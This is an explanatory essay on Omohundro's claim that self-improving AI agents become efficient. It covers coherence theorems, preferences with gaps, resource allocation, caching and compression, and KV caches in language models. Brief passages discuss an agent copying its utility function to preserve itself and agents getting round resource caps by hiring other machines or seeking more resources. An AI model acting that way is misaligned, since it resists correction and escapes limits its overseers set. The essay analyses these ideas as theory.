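Natural selection also removes waste, but Omohundro thought it does so only in situations that actually occur. He recalled a male bird that mistook its reflection in the bumper of his family's car for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among such bumpers, males that ignored their reflections would have left more offspring. Because they hadn't, the fault had not harmed them, and selection had not removed it.

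A self-improving system can examine situations it has never met. Omohundro expected it to "proactively consider all possibilities" and to remove any vulnerability it discovered. This is an advantage over evolution, since such a system could find the fault before it saw a car. But considering possibilities takes computing, and an agent that weighs the computing against the benefit will look first for faults that are likely to cause large losses and will never consider every possibility.

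Evolution can also leave a fault in place while something exploits it. One of Smith's examples is the vampire bat *Diaemus youngi*, which walks towards a hen somewhat as a chick would. The hen offers it the warm patch of skin she uses to incubate eggs, and the bat drinks her blood. A hen that drove off everything resembling a chick would be safe from the bat but might lose some of her own chicks, so the repair could do her more harm than the fault does.

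### Faults that are not worth repairing

Bostrom applied the same reasoning to Dutch books. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that has a policy of never betting, has little to lose from some incoherent beliefs. It may even gain by avoiding the effort of making all its beliefs consistent. If the agent with the two tickets expects to meet such a bookmaker once in a thousand years, its error costs it less than two cents a year on average. If correcting the error takes a dollar's worth of computing, the agent would need more than fifty years to recover that dollar.

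This reply is strong against the Dutch book but weaker against the loop of cities, because the driver can waste all its money on fuel at ordinary prices even if nobody tries to exploit it. An efficient agent has most reason to repair faults of this kind.

The philosopher Adam Bales went further than Bostrom. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) pointed out that consistent preferences protect an agent against only one narrow form of exploitation, the money pump. Someone can still profit at the agent's expense by feeding it false information, as fraudsters do, or by knowing more about the market, as investors do. The agent may therefore do better to put its effort into learning finance than into making its preferences consistent.

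Majority voting on a company board can produce cyclic preferences even when each director's preferences are consistent. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. A majority then favours X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Smith inferred that societies whose voting methods allow such cycles are exploitable, and that other societies will outcompete them over time. Bales argued instead that boards work under fierce commercial pressure and still decide by majority vote, so presumably the cycles do little harm in practice or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. The survival of boards supports Bales, although a board can also avoid most of the harm by not reopening a question once it has voted.

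### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley denied that anyone had proved Omohundro's claim. He uses "coherence theorem" to mean a theorem showing that any agent which can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. He examined the theorems that writers on AI usually cite and found that none of them shows this.

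Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses. It shows that an agent acts as an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it prefers a gamble that includes a chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
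- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B when that chance is low enough.

Dutch book arguments involve losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest to establishing that avoiding waste makes an agent rational, because it shows that an agent avoids dominated policies only by maximising expected utility. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

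Thornley mainly disputes completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it to the album. But they may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, and the person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

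Such a person seems easy to exploit. They hold the egg and a dollar, and they are willing to swap both for the album because they don't prefer what they have. Then they are willing to swap the album for the egg alone. If they make both trades, they end up with the egg and have lost a dollar.

But their preferences don't force them to make the second swap. Thornley proposed a policy that prevents the loss, under which an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The person has already given up the egg with a dollar, so they keep the album when offered the egg alone. Thornley showed that an agent following this policy never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from the later ones. So an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every money pump of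 this kind without being an expected-utility maximiser.

The policy requires the agent to remember enough of what it has turned down to recognise a worse option. An agent short of memory might find it easier to settle on a rate of exchange between eggs and albums. That would be a practical reason to complete its preferences, but it depends on how scarce memory is and does not prove that every rational agent must do so.

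Thornley traced the gap in Omohundro's proof to the step from "no loops" to a complete ranking. The egg owner's preferences contain no loop, yet they don't form a complete ranking. Omohundro's proof also leaves out the continuity axiom, about which Bales reached a similar conclusion. An agent that breaks this axiom may pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk is 10 per cent, one in a million or smaller. This behaviour may be strange, but the agent gets something it wants for each penny, so it suffers no guaranteed loss.

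One critic replied in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* with a short theorem of his own. It concerns an agent that puts a price on moving from any possible world to any other. If no sequence of moves can return the agent to where it started at a net cost, its preferences contain no loop like the driver's. Thornley accepted the proof but disputed calling it a coherence theorem. It rules out loops without establishing expected-utility maximisation, and it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. The two agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or had only left out a premise.

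The critic held that coherence theorems can't show that an AI will have goals in the first place. Two essays listed in the AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* disagree on this point, as their titles show: Rohin Shah's "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior" and Katja Grace's "Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior".

Bales showed that the step to goals is difficult because, with enough freedom in choosing the utility function, one can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility. The driver may enjoy being in San Francisco on Monday, Berkeley on Tuesday and Palo Alto on Wednesday, in which case the $15 buys what it wants. An observer must already know something about the driver's goal to call the trips waste. So even a proof that efficient agents maximise expected utility would not establish the premise that more output serves their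 goals.

### Whether self-improvement leads to rationality

Omohundro's conclusion also depends on the agent noticing its faults and wanting to remove them. In *Let’s talk about “Convergent Rationality”* (2019), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger doubted that every AI would do so. He considered a program that learns to classify examples and is scored on accuracy. If accuracy were its goal, it could score 100 per cent by tampering with the test so that every example belonged to the same class. In his experience, such programs did not do this even when they could. They adjusted their predictions and treated the test as fixed.

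Krueger suspected that imperfectly rational agents sometimes become more rational, but only up to a limit. He compared them to someone who starts at a finite number and keeps adding 1, never reaching ω, the first infinite ordinal. Similarly, an agent might need to start with a certain kind of rationality to reach anything beyond it. He also thought that rationality is largely a design choice, because engineers can make an agent short-sighted or give it a fixed, faulty model of the world.

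The best reply in the discussion that followed describes an otherwise rational agent that is certain 51 is prime, although it is 3 × 17. No evidence can change the agent's mind. But if it builds a successor, it has no reason to write this belief into the new program, because it expects any competent reasoner to work out that 51 is prime. The successor does the arithmetic and avoids the error, even though the first agent never recognised it.

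The reply works for mistaken beliefs that a successor can check. It is less convincing for preferences, because the agent has a reason to pass those on. Bales made this point about preference loops. To build a successor without the loop, the driver has to leave out one of its three preferences, such as the one for Palo Alto over Berkeley. The successor will then pay to go from Palo Alto to Berkeley and stay there, while the original would have paid to come back. By the original's preferences, the successor is paying to make things worse. The driver might accept this if it could foresee ending up in Palo Alto without a dollar, but its preferences give it no basis for choosing which of the three to give up.

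Other commenters thought that AI systems would become rational because people would build them that way. Someone who wants to cure Alzheimer's disease would find a system that pursues this goal effectively useful, and people can apply the techniques behind a harmless classifier to building one. On this view, Krueger may be right about classifiers, but expected-utility maximisers may still appear because people want them.

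The question was still open in 2025. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, a forum essay already cited by January of that year, asks whether minds can also develop into something other than the agent von Neumann and Morgenstern described. One commenter suggested that an agent acts somewhat like a VNM agent if it cares about the future, and exactly like one if it cares only about the distant future. If so, the efficiency drive comes in degrees, and it is weaker in an agent like Gallow's, which would rather not pause its calculation of pi. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a case for minds that have many values, which is also a reason to expect more than one outcome.

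### Efficiency in agents that are only roughly rational

Bales thought one could defend the weaker claim that pressure towards competence will push advanced AI closer to being unexploitable, especially in situations it meets often or where exploitation is a serious risk. Most of the argument for efficiency requires only this weaker claim.

The break-even rule tolerates a good deal of error, because the improvements that matter most are also the easiest to judge correctly. The agent with 1,000 units of compute did best by making four improvements, each of which raised its output per unit by 10 per cent. If it had expected the fourth to add only 9 per cent, it would have stopped at three and lost about half a per cent of its total output. It would have made the mistake of going on to the fifth only if it had expected a gain of more than 23 per cent.

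An agent with gaps in its preferences still has part of the efficiency drive. A robot might win 50 chess games and compose 10 songs a day, with no rate of exchange between the two. If an improvement speeds up all its work, the break-even rule applies as before, because the robot can have more of both. It will also accept a change that gives it 55 wins and 10 songs, but it has no preference about a change that gives it 60 wins and 8 songs. The argument lets us predict that this robot will get rid of plain waste, but not how it will divide its memory between chess and music.

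Loops in an agent's preferences do the most damage, because the agent can waste whatever it saves. A driver with such a loop would, at every stage of the journey, want a car that halved the cost of each trip to $2.50. The driver would then go round forty times instead of twenty and still end up in Palo Alto with no money left.

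## How an efficient agent divides resources among its parts

An agent with no loops in its preferences can still divide its resources badly, as the chess robot with the complete endgame table did. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to correct such faults early by moving resources between its parts until a small increase in resources would add the same expected utility in every part. He called this condition the resource balance principle, and it follows from maximising expected utility with limited resources.

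### Deriving the rule

Suppose an agent has R units of a resource to divide among *n* parts. Part 1 gets r₁ units, part 2 gets r₂, and so on, and the agent's expected utility U depends on all of these amounts. The agent wants the division that makes U as large as possible, subject to the constraint that

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = R

The standard way to solve such a problem is to introduce an extra unknown, the Lagrange multiplier λ, and form the expression

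L = U(r₁, …, rₙ) − λ × (r₁ + … + rₙ − R)

At the best division, a tiny change in any one of the amounts leaves L unchanged. Setting the derivative of L with respect to each amount to zero gives

∂U/∂r₁ = ∂U/∂r₂ = … = ∂U/∂rₙ = λ

Each derivative is the marginal value of the resource in one part, so all the marginal values must be equal. If another unit were worth 3 in one part and 2 in another, the agent could gain about 1 by moving a unit from the second part to the first.

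The multiplier λ is the shadow price of the resource. A small extra amount raises the agent's expected utility by λ per unit, whichever part gets it, because the marginal value is the same in every part that uses the resource. When the agent has more of the resource than it can use, as with the robot on free mains electricity, λ is zero. It may also be that a part should get none of the resource. If even the first unit of memory in a module for composing songs would be worth less than λ, the chess robot should not have that module.

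### Two programs sharing a memory

In his Stanford lecture, Omohundro applied the rule to two programs that share a fixed amount of memory and should finish as quickly as possible. The utility is the negative of their total running time. He gave no figures, so suppose that the programs share 30 units of memory, and that program A takes 400/s₁ seconds with s₁ units and program B takes 100/s₂ seconds with s₂ units.

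One more unit of memory shortens A's run by about 400/s₁² seconds and B's by about 100/s₂². These marginal speed-ups are equal when s₁ is twice s₂, so A should get 20 units and B 10. The table compares this with two other divisions that might seem fair.

| Memory for A and B | Run time of A | Run time of B | Total time | Marginal speed-up of A | Marginal speed-up of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | 26.7 s | 6.7 s | 33.3 s | 1.78 s per unit | 0.44 s per unit |
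| 24 and 6 | 16.7 s | 16.7 s | 33.3 s | 0.69 s per unit | 2.78 s per unit |
| 20 and 10 | 20 s | 10 s | 30 s | 1 s per unit | 1 s per unit |

The two programs take a total of 33.3 seconds if they get equal memory. The total is the same if A gets four times as much memory as B because it has four times as much work, which makes their run times equal. The best division instead equalises the time that one more unit of memory would save in each program.

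The shadow price of memory here is one second per unit, and the agent can use it to judge other changes. Suppose compressing some data would free 3 units of memory but add time for unpacking. From the shadow price alone, the agent can estimate that the freed memory would save about 3 seconds, which is a good first estimate and doesn't require planning the whole memory again. The exact saving is 2.7 seconds, because each extra unit helps a little less than the one before, so the agent should accept the compression if unpacking takes less than 2.7 seconds.

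Omohundro compared the two programs to two gases on either side of a piston, which moves until the pressures are equal. He applied the same reasoning to the number and type of processors, the levels of a memory system, network bandwidth, power distribution and heat removal. The same reasoning also covers how accurate each calculation should be, which memories to keep, and how to divide time between thinking and acting.

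### Where the rule needs care

Omohundro assumed that each extra unit of space usually brings a smaller benefit than the last. Without this assumption, a division with equal marginal values can be the worst one instead of the best. Suppose each of two learning tasks yields s² units of utility from s hours of training, and the agent has ten hours. Five hours on each yields 25 + 25 = 50, and the marginal values are equal. Ten hours on either task alone yields 100. An agent that faces increasing returns has to compare the total utility of different divisions, including those that give one task no time.

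Some resources come only in large blocks. If the 30 units of memory are on two cards of 15 and each card can serve only one program, the programs take a total of 33.3 seconds. Another unit would save four times as much time on program A as on B, but the agent cannot move single units between them. Even when the agent can move memory, doing so may take time. If rearranging the memory takes a minute and saves 3.3 seconds per run, the agent should do it only if it expects to run the programs more than 18 times.

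Parts can also depend on each other so closely that neither has a useful marginal value of its own. For example, a body might have ten units of space for its heart and lungs, with each unit of either organ able to handle one litre of oxygen a minute. The smaller organ limits how much oxygen reaches the muscles, so the best division is five units each. Adding a unit to only one organ then delivers no more oxygen, but adding one to each delivers another litre a minute, so space has a shadow price of half a litre a minute per unit. The agent finds the right division by matching the capacities of the two organs, since an agent that tested them one at a time would conclude that extra space was worthless.

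The agent must also know the marginal values, at least roughly. Omohundro suggested that a system could use machine learning to estimate how fast its algorithms run and how well its memory performs. Small errors do little harm. If the agent gives A 19 units and B 11, the two programs take 30.14 seconds, less than 0.5 per cent above the minimum. Detecting such a small difference could take more effort than it is worth. If run times vary at random with a standard deviation of one second, the agent would need almost 400 runs of each arrangement to be reasonably sure which was faster.

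Omohundro extended the principle to corporations, cities, ecosystems, natural language and mathematics. A corporation that seeks profit can at least estimate what another dollar would earn in each division. But an ecosystem has no goal, so its "marginal value" is undefined until someone specifies whose utility it is supposed to serve.

### Spare copies as insurance

Resources that do nothing on most days can still have a high marginal value. Suppose an agent has a memory that is worth 1,000 units of utility to it. Each stored copy has a probability of 0.1 of failing, independently of the others, and takes up storage worth 5 units. The agent loses the memory only if every copy fails, so the expected cost of keeping *n* copies is

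5n + 1,000 × 0.1ⁿ

| Copies | Cost of storage | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.1 | 20.1 |

The agent should keep three copies. The third uses 5 units of storage and reduces the expected loss by 9, while a fourth would use another 5 units and reduce the loss by only 0.9. Deleting the two spare copies would save 10 units of storage but add 99 to the expected loss. Someone who inspected the system on an ordinary day might still mistake them for waste, because the agent would not be reading them.

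The cost of 5 is the shadow price of the storage that a copy occupies, so the right number of copies depends on what else the agent stores. If memory becomes scarcer and the shadow price rises to 10, the third copy is no longer worth keeping.

Omohundro expected redundancy to be very important to such systems. He thought an agent would replicate its utility function, the part whose loss would harm it most, and lock the copies in safe places. He classed this as self-preservation rather than efficiency, but the same calculation determines how many copies the agent should keep. If the utility function is worth a million units instead of 1,000, and the other figures stay the same, the agent should keep six copies. Each tenfold increase in value justifies only one more copy, so even an extremely valuable part doesn't justify filling the memory with duplicates.

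Where the agent keeps the copies can matter more than how many it has. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that a fire destroys everything in the building. With all three copies of the first memory inside, the fire adds about 10 units to the expected loss, and more copies in the same building would not reduce this. Moving one copy to a building with no such risk reduces the expected loss from fire to about 1, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 9 units of utility to move it.

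### Hearts, lungs and symmorphosis

At the Singularity Summit, Omohundro explained the principle by asking his audience to imagine designing a human body. If enlarging the heart would raise expected utility more than enlarging the lungs by the same amount, the designer should give some of the lungs' space to the heart. He argued that this gives a rational framework for understanding how living things are built. Biologists had already been testing a similar idea for more than twenty years.

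In 1981 Ewald Weibel and Charles Richard Taylor proposed the hypothesis of symmorphosis, that animals have an "economy of design" and no part has more capacity than the whole system needs. In *The concept of symmorphosis* (1991), Weibel, Taylor and Hoppeler noted that earlier claims of economical design relied largely on anecdotes. Under their hypothesis, structure quantitatively matches function within a defined system. They considered this strictness an advantage because measurements could refute the hypothesis.

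The first test concerned the respiratory system of mammals, which takes oxygen from the air and delivers it to the muscles. Researchers checked how well the structures along this route matched the amount of oxygen the system can handle. According to the reference entry *symmorphosis*, the blood, the heart, the capillaries in the muscles and the mitochondria (the parts of a cell that use oxygen to release energy) were well matched to that amount, but the lungs can handle more oxygen than the body demands.

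Later work found mismatches elsewhere. *Evidence of a metabolic reserve in the skeletal muscle of elderly people* reports that the mitochondria of elderly people could use more oxygen than their circulation delivers, and presents this as a challenge to symmorphosis. *Effects of high-intensity interval training with hyperbaric oxygen* cites evidence of the opposite in endurance athletes, whose mitochondria, rather than their oxygen supply, limited their peak oxygen uptake. Weibel's encyclopedia article *Symmorphosis* attributes the match to how the body regulates its structures during growth and maintenance. If so, this regulation seems to become less accurate with old age and hard training.

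*Evidence of a metabolic reserve in the skeletal muscle of elderly people* describes an experiment on young rats in which Hepple and colleagues reduced both the delivery of oxygen to a muscle and the muscle's capacity to use it. Together, the two reductions lowered the muscle's maximum oxygen uptake more than either did alone. In the imaginary body with ten units of space, where the smaller organ sets the limit, two reductions together would do no more harm than the larger one alone. The result suggests that several steps limit the flow of oxygen at once. If so, each organ has a marginal value, as Omohundro's argument requires, and the best design need not match capacities exactly.

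The biologists Theodore Garland and Raymond Huey (1987), and later Robert Dudley and Carl Gans (1991), criticised symmorphosis for expecting too much of natural selection, which favours animals that do better than their rivals and need not produce the best possible design. Another difficulty is that many organs have several jobs. As *symmorphosis* points out, blood and blood vessels do not belong only to the respiratory system. Capacity that looks excessive for carrying oxygen may therefore be needed for something else.

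Supporters have also described the hypothesis in different ways. *Principles of Animal Design* (1998), in a definition recorded by the Library of Congress, says that structure should satisfy the requirements of the system but not exceed them. Weibel (2000), in his book *Symmorphosis*, predicts enough capacity for the highest demand the animal can expect, possibly with a safety margin. A margin is sensible insurance, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because one can call any surplus a safety margin. For the stored memory, one can calculate that two spare copies are worthwhile and a third is not. The same calculation for the lungs would require knowing how often an animal needs more oxygen than usual, how much harm a shortage does, and how much the extra lung tissue burdens the animal.

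The evidence supports a rough balance in one well-studied system. It tests Omohundro's principle only indirectly, because the researchers compared the organs' capacities, not their marginal value to the animal. Excess lung capacity could be consistent with the principle if lung tissue needs few resources for the protection it gives. Failures of symmorphosis are also weaker evidence against the principle for an agent that can redesign itself, since it could move resources directly between its parts, whereas animals inherit their organs.

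### What a cap on resources does

Omohundro worried that powerful systems would keep acquiring more resources. As one remedy, he considered giving them goals with built-in limits on resource use. He later described a system that is allowed to run only on particular hardware, for a set period and with a fixed budget of energy and other resources.

It seems obvious that an agent with a tight budget will try harder to be efficient, but this depends on its utility function. The following derivation is not Omohundro's. Let R be the capped resource, *e* the output per unit of it, and Q = eR the total output. The marginal value of efficiency is the rate at which utility rises with *e*:

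dU/de = R × U′(Q)

A tighter cap has two opposite effects on this. An improvement now applies to fewer units of the resource, which makes it less valuable. But the agent also produces less, so each extra unit of output may be worth more to it. To see which effect is larger, differentiate with respect to R:

d/dR [R × U′(eR)] = U′(Q) + Q × U″(Q)

Tightening the cap raises the marginal value of efficiency only if this expression is negative, which means that

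−Q × U″(Q) / U′(Q) > 1

The left-hand side is roughly the percentage by which the marginal value of output rises when output falls by 1 per cent. The table shows three utility functions, with *e* equal to 1 and a cap that falls from 100 units to 50. The figures are comparable only within a row, because each function has its own utility scale.

| Utility | −Q U″/U′ | Marginal value of efficiency at R = 100 | At R = 50 |
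|---|---|---|---|
| −1/Q | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| √Q | 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Q | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With U = −1/Q, running short is very harmful and having plenty adds little, as with the oxygen supply in a submarine. Halving the cap doubles the marginal value of efficiency. With U = √Q, extra output also loses value as it accumulates, but more slowly, and halving the cap reduces the marginal value of efficiency by about 29 per cent. The chess robot that counts its wins is in the last row, so halving its energy budget halves what it would gain from using energy more efficiently.

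If the resource was not scarce before, however, a cap can create an efficiency drive. Suppose the chess robot needs 100 joules for each game and has 200. It has no reason to save energy. A cap of 90 joules gives it a reason, because it can no longer play as well as it otherwise could. Reducing the cap further, to 45, weakens the drive if the robot's chance of winning is proportional to the energy it uses well, because each improvement is then worth less.

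The derivation also assumes that the agent makes improvements with a resource other than the capped one, such as computing time when energy is capped. If improvements use the capped resource itself, the break-even rule applies, and a smaller budget justifies using less of it for any given gain, whatever the shape of the utility function.

A tighter cap has a more consistent effect on the agent's reason to get round it. The shadow price of the capped resource, e × U′(eR), measures this reason. When the cap falls from 100 to 50, the shadow price quadruples for U = −1/Q, rises by about 41 per cent for U = √Q, and stays the same for the robot that counts wins. Under the tighter cap, an agent with utility √Q therefore has less reason to become more efficient and more reason to obtain extra resources. Omohundro likewise warns that systems with built-in limits would still be under pressure to increase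 their resources if they could.

A budget can hold if the agent's goal penalises exceeding it by more than the agent could gain from doing so. But the designer has to decide what the budget covers. Omohundro noted that an AI forbidden to improve itself could hire others to take the actions it wants. An agent with an energy budget could likewise use other machines, unless the budget includes the energy they use on its behalf. The agent can also replace a capped resource with an uncapped one. For example, cutting the two programs' memory from 30 units to 20, with no limit on time, increases the time they take to finish from 30 seconds to 45.

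## Caching, compression and forgetting

An agent can often save memory by using more time, or save time by using more memory. In his Stanford lecture, Omohundro drew this trade-off for a single task as a curve showing the average running time of the fastest program of each size.

The most straightforward program for the task lies somewhere in the middle of the curve. The agent can make it smaller by compressing parts of the code, but then it has to unpack them at every run. Cleverer tricks lead to the smallest program that does the task, which is slower still. The agent can also use more memory to save time. It can write out the steps of a loop one after another, so the program doesn't have to check after each round whether to start another. It can also store answers, either in the program from the start or as they come up (memoisation). A complete table of answers, like the chess robot's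 endgame table, is at the far end of the curve.

Memoisation helps most when a program keeps returning to the same sub-problem. In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on), each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A program can find the 30th number by first finding the 29th and the 28th, and each of those in the same way. This takes 832,039 additions, because the program works out the early numbers again and again. If it stores each number when it first computes it, it needs only 28 additions. It can also discard older numbers as it goes, since each step uses only the last two.

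The curve usually flattens as programs get larger, partly because an agent can store the most useful answers first. Suppose a program receives four different questions, A, B, C and D, which make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of its requests. The program takes 2 seconds to work out any answer and almost no time to look one up.

| Answers stored | Average time per request |
|---|---|
| None | 2 s |
| A | 1 s |
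| A and B | 0.5 s |
| A, B and C | 0.25 s |
| All four | 0 s |

The first stored answer saves a second per request, while the fourth saves a quarter of a second and uses as much memory.

### When to keep a result

Suppose an agent has just computed something that it will want again. Let *c* be the time it would take to compute the result again, *s* the cost of storing it for one second, and T the time until its next use. The agent should keep the result if

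s × T < c

which is the same as

T < c / s

Suppose a computation takes 2 seconds, and the memory that holds its result has a shadow price of 0.01 seconds of computing per second of storage. The break-even interval is 2 / 0.01 = 200 seconds. If the agent needs the result every three minutes, storing it between uses is equivalent to 1.8 seconds of computing, so the agent should keep it. If the agent needs it every four minutes, storage is equivalent to 2.4 seconds, so the agent should delete the result and recompute it each time.

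The program with four questions can use the same rule. If it receives one request a minute on average, question A comes up about every 120 seconds, B every 240, and C and D every 480. At this price, it should store only the answer to A. It should also store the answer to B if the price of memory falls below about 0.0083, and all four answers only if the price falls below about 0.0042.

### The five-minute rule

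Storing a result can also save the agent from having to fetch it from somewhere slower. Gray and Putzolu (1985), in *The 5 Minute Rule for Trading Memory for Disc Accesses*, a technical report for the computer maker Tandem, asked when a record should stay in main memory and when a computer should read it from disc each time. They published their answer as *The 5 Minute Rule for Trading Memory for Disk Accesses* (1987). It is the caching rule with prices:

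RI = A$ / (M$ × B)

RI is the break-even interval between uses, in seconds. A$ is the price of disc equipment that can make one access per second, M$ is the price of a byte of memory, and B is the size of the record in bytes. A record that a program reads every RI seconds needs 1/RI accesses per second, so reading it from disc costs A$/RI. Keeping it in memory costs M$ × B. Setting these two costs equal gives the formula.

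On a Tandem system, one disc access per second cost about $2,000 and a kilobyte of memory cost $5. Keeping a one-kilobyte record in memory therefore saved money if it was accessed more often than every 400 seconds, which Gray and Putzolu rounded to five minutes. The break-even interval was more than an hour for a 100-byte record and about two minutes for a 4-kilobyte record.

One customer wanted to keep a 500-megabyte database entirely in memory. Gray and Putzolu estimated that keeping it on disc would be $1 million cheaper and still fast enough. They then assumed that about 64 per cent of accesses go to 4 per cent of the data. Keeping only that 4 per cent in memory would save another $270,000, because the customer could buy fewer discs.

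*The Five-Minute Rule Ten Years Later* (1997) found that five minutes was still right for pages that programs read in random order. *The Five-Minute Rule for the Cloud*, a 2025 revision by Duwe, Anadiotis and colleagues, calculated intervals of 12 hours for a hard disc sold in 2018 and 108 hours for one sold in 2024. The two discs make about the same number of accesses per second, but the newer one holds ten times as much and costs far more. The formula treats a disc's whole price as the cost of accesses, even if the buyer mainly wanted the capacity.

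Duwe and colleagues replaced the formula with one for companies that rent storage over a network and pay per request. At Amazon's price of $0.0000004 per request, they found that a cache saves money from about seven requests a second, which would cost around one cent an hour without it. If the system must also answer quickly, it may have to send the same request several times and use the first reply. A cache then saves money from just two requests an hour.

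Zhang, Mailthody and colleagues (2025), in *From Minutes to Seconds*, revised the rule for AI hardware, replacing discs with fast flash drives. The current version of their paper, *Five-Minute Rule 40 Years Later* (2025), adds the cost of the processor that handles each read. For blocks of 512 bytes, the break-even interval is about 34 seconds with an ordinary processor and about 5 seconds with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. In their model, the GPU's memory costs three times as much per byte as the ordinary processor's, and the GPU handles each read for less than a fifth of the cost. Both differences favour reading from the drive.

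Zhang and colleagues modelled these intervals rather than measuring them. They assumed drives designed for very small reads and used relative manufacturing costs instead of market prices, which can change quickly. According to Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected*, the price of memory for AI servers roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026. If nothing else changed, that would halve the break-even interval, so an agent that follows the rule has to keep updating the prices.

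### When the next use is uncertain

An agent often doesn't know when it will next want a result. Lipcon and Purohit (2026), in *Optimizing cloud economics with linear elastic caching*, compare such an agent to a skier on a trip of unknown length who must decide each day whether to rent or buy skis. The classic solution is to rent until the total rent equals the purchase price, and then buy.

For a cache, this means storing a result until the storage has used as many resources as computing the result again would, and then deleting it. The agent with the 2-second computation would keep its result for 200 seconds. If it needs the result again within that time, it uses resources only for storage, as it would have done with perfect foresight. If it needs the result later, it will have used the equivalent of 2 seconds of computation on storage and will need another 2 seconds to compute the result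 again. An agent with perfect foresight would have deleted the result at once and used only the 2 seconds needed to recompute it. This policy therefore never uses more than twice the minimum resources.

An agent that can predict its requests can manage its cache better. At Google, Lipcon and Purohit's team built a small decision tree to set how long each page stays in the cache of Spanner, the company's distributed database. The tree had to be very simple, because Spanner handles billions of requests per second and a slow prediction would use up the savings. Compared with a cache of fixed size, the tree-managed cache used 15.5 per cent less memory and had 5.5 per cent more misses, meaning requests for data that was no longer in the cache. Most of the extra misses were for data that took few resources to fetch, and the total cost fell by about 5 per cent.

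### Reusing what a language model has read

When a language model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word). It can store these results in a KV cache and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default cache lifetime of five minutes, which restarts with each use.

In October 2025, Anthropic charged 1.25 times the normal price to read a text and store it for five minutes, twice the normal price to store it for an hour, and a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. Sending the text twice within five minutes cost 1.35 times the normal price with the cache and twice the normal price without it. The cache lowers the expected cost if the chance of a second request in that time is above about 28 per cent. One-hour storage saves money only after two reuses, because one reuse brings the total to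 2.1 times the normal price, compared with 2 without the cache.

Fetching a stored result can also take longer than computing it again. *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU* (2026) gives an example with GLM-5.3, an open-weight language model. Each token took up 48.4 kilobytes in the cache, and the computer could process 52,200 tokens per second. To be faster than recomputing, a cache therefore had to deliver at least 2.53 gigabytes per second, whatever the length of the prompt. A cache on a remote server delivered at most 1.71 gigabytes per second, so loading from it was always slower than recomputing. Loading could still be worthwhile when other work was waiting, because it left the GPUs free to do that work.

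Software agents built on language models often wait for a person to reply or a program to finish, and their stored context takes up memory while they wait. *Compositional Performance Modeling of LLM Inference Clusters with Hierarchical KV Caching* (2026) simulated the effect of deleting this context after 60 idle seconds. The memory in use fell by 87 per cent for one model and 93 per cent for a larger one, while the wait for the first word of a reply grew by 7 and 4 per cent respectively. Deleting the context is worthwhile only if something else can use the freed memory.

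*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) found that longer waits do not always justify longer storage. With a small storage budget, the best plan kept the context of agents waiting for a user for less time than that of agents waiting for another agent. With a larger budget, it did the opposite. As the resource balance principle implies, the best storage time depends on how much recomputing the agent avoids for each extra unit of storage.

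### Giving likely messages short codes

An agent can also save memory by storing the same information in fewer bits. Suppose the program with four questions keeps a log of which question each request contained. If it gives every question a code of the same length, it needs 2 bits per entry. But half the entries are A, so it can save space by giving A a shorter code:

| Question | Probability | Code | Length |
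|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 bit |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 bits |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 bits |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 bits |

The average code length is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits, so a log of 1,000 entries takes about 1,750 bits instead of 2,000. The program can read the log without separators between entries because no code is the beginning of another.

The ideal length for a message of probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*) bits, which gives an average of

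H = Σ *p* × log₂(1/*p*)

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that no code can do better on average if the messages are independent and the reader must be able to recover them exactly. The saving depends on knowing the probabilities. If all four questions were equally common, this code would use 2.25 bits per entry, which is more than an uncompressed entry uses.

### When to leave data uncompressed

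The agent needs time to unpack compressed data before using it. Suppose it can halve the size of the result that took 2 seconds to compute. Storing it then takes 0.005 seconds per second instead of 0.01, but each use requires 0.1 seconds of unpacking. The table shows the total time per use for different intervals between uses, excluding the one-time compression.

| Time between uses | Store uncompressed | Store compressed | Delete and recompute |
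|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.1 s | 0.15 s | 2 s |
| 100 s | 1 s | 0.6 s | 2 s |
| 300 s | 3 s | 1.6 s | 2 s |
| 500 s | 5 s | 2.6 s | 2 s |

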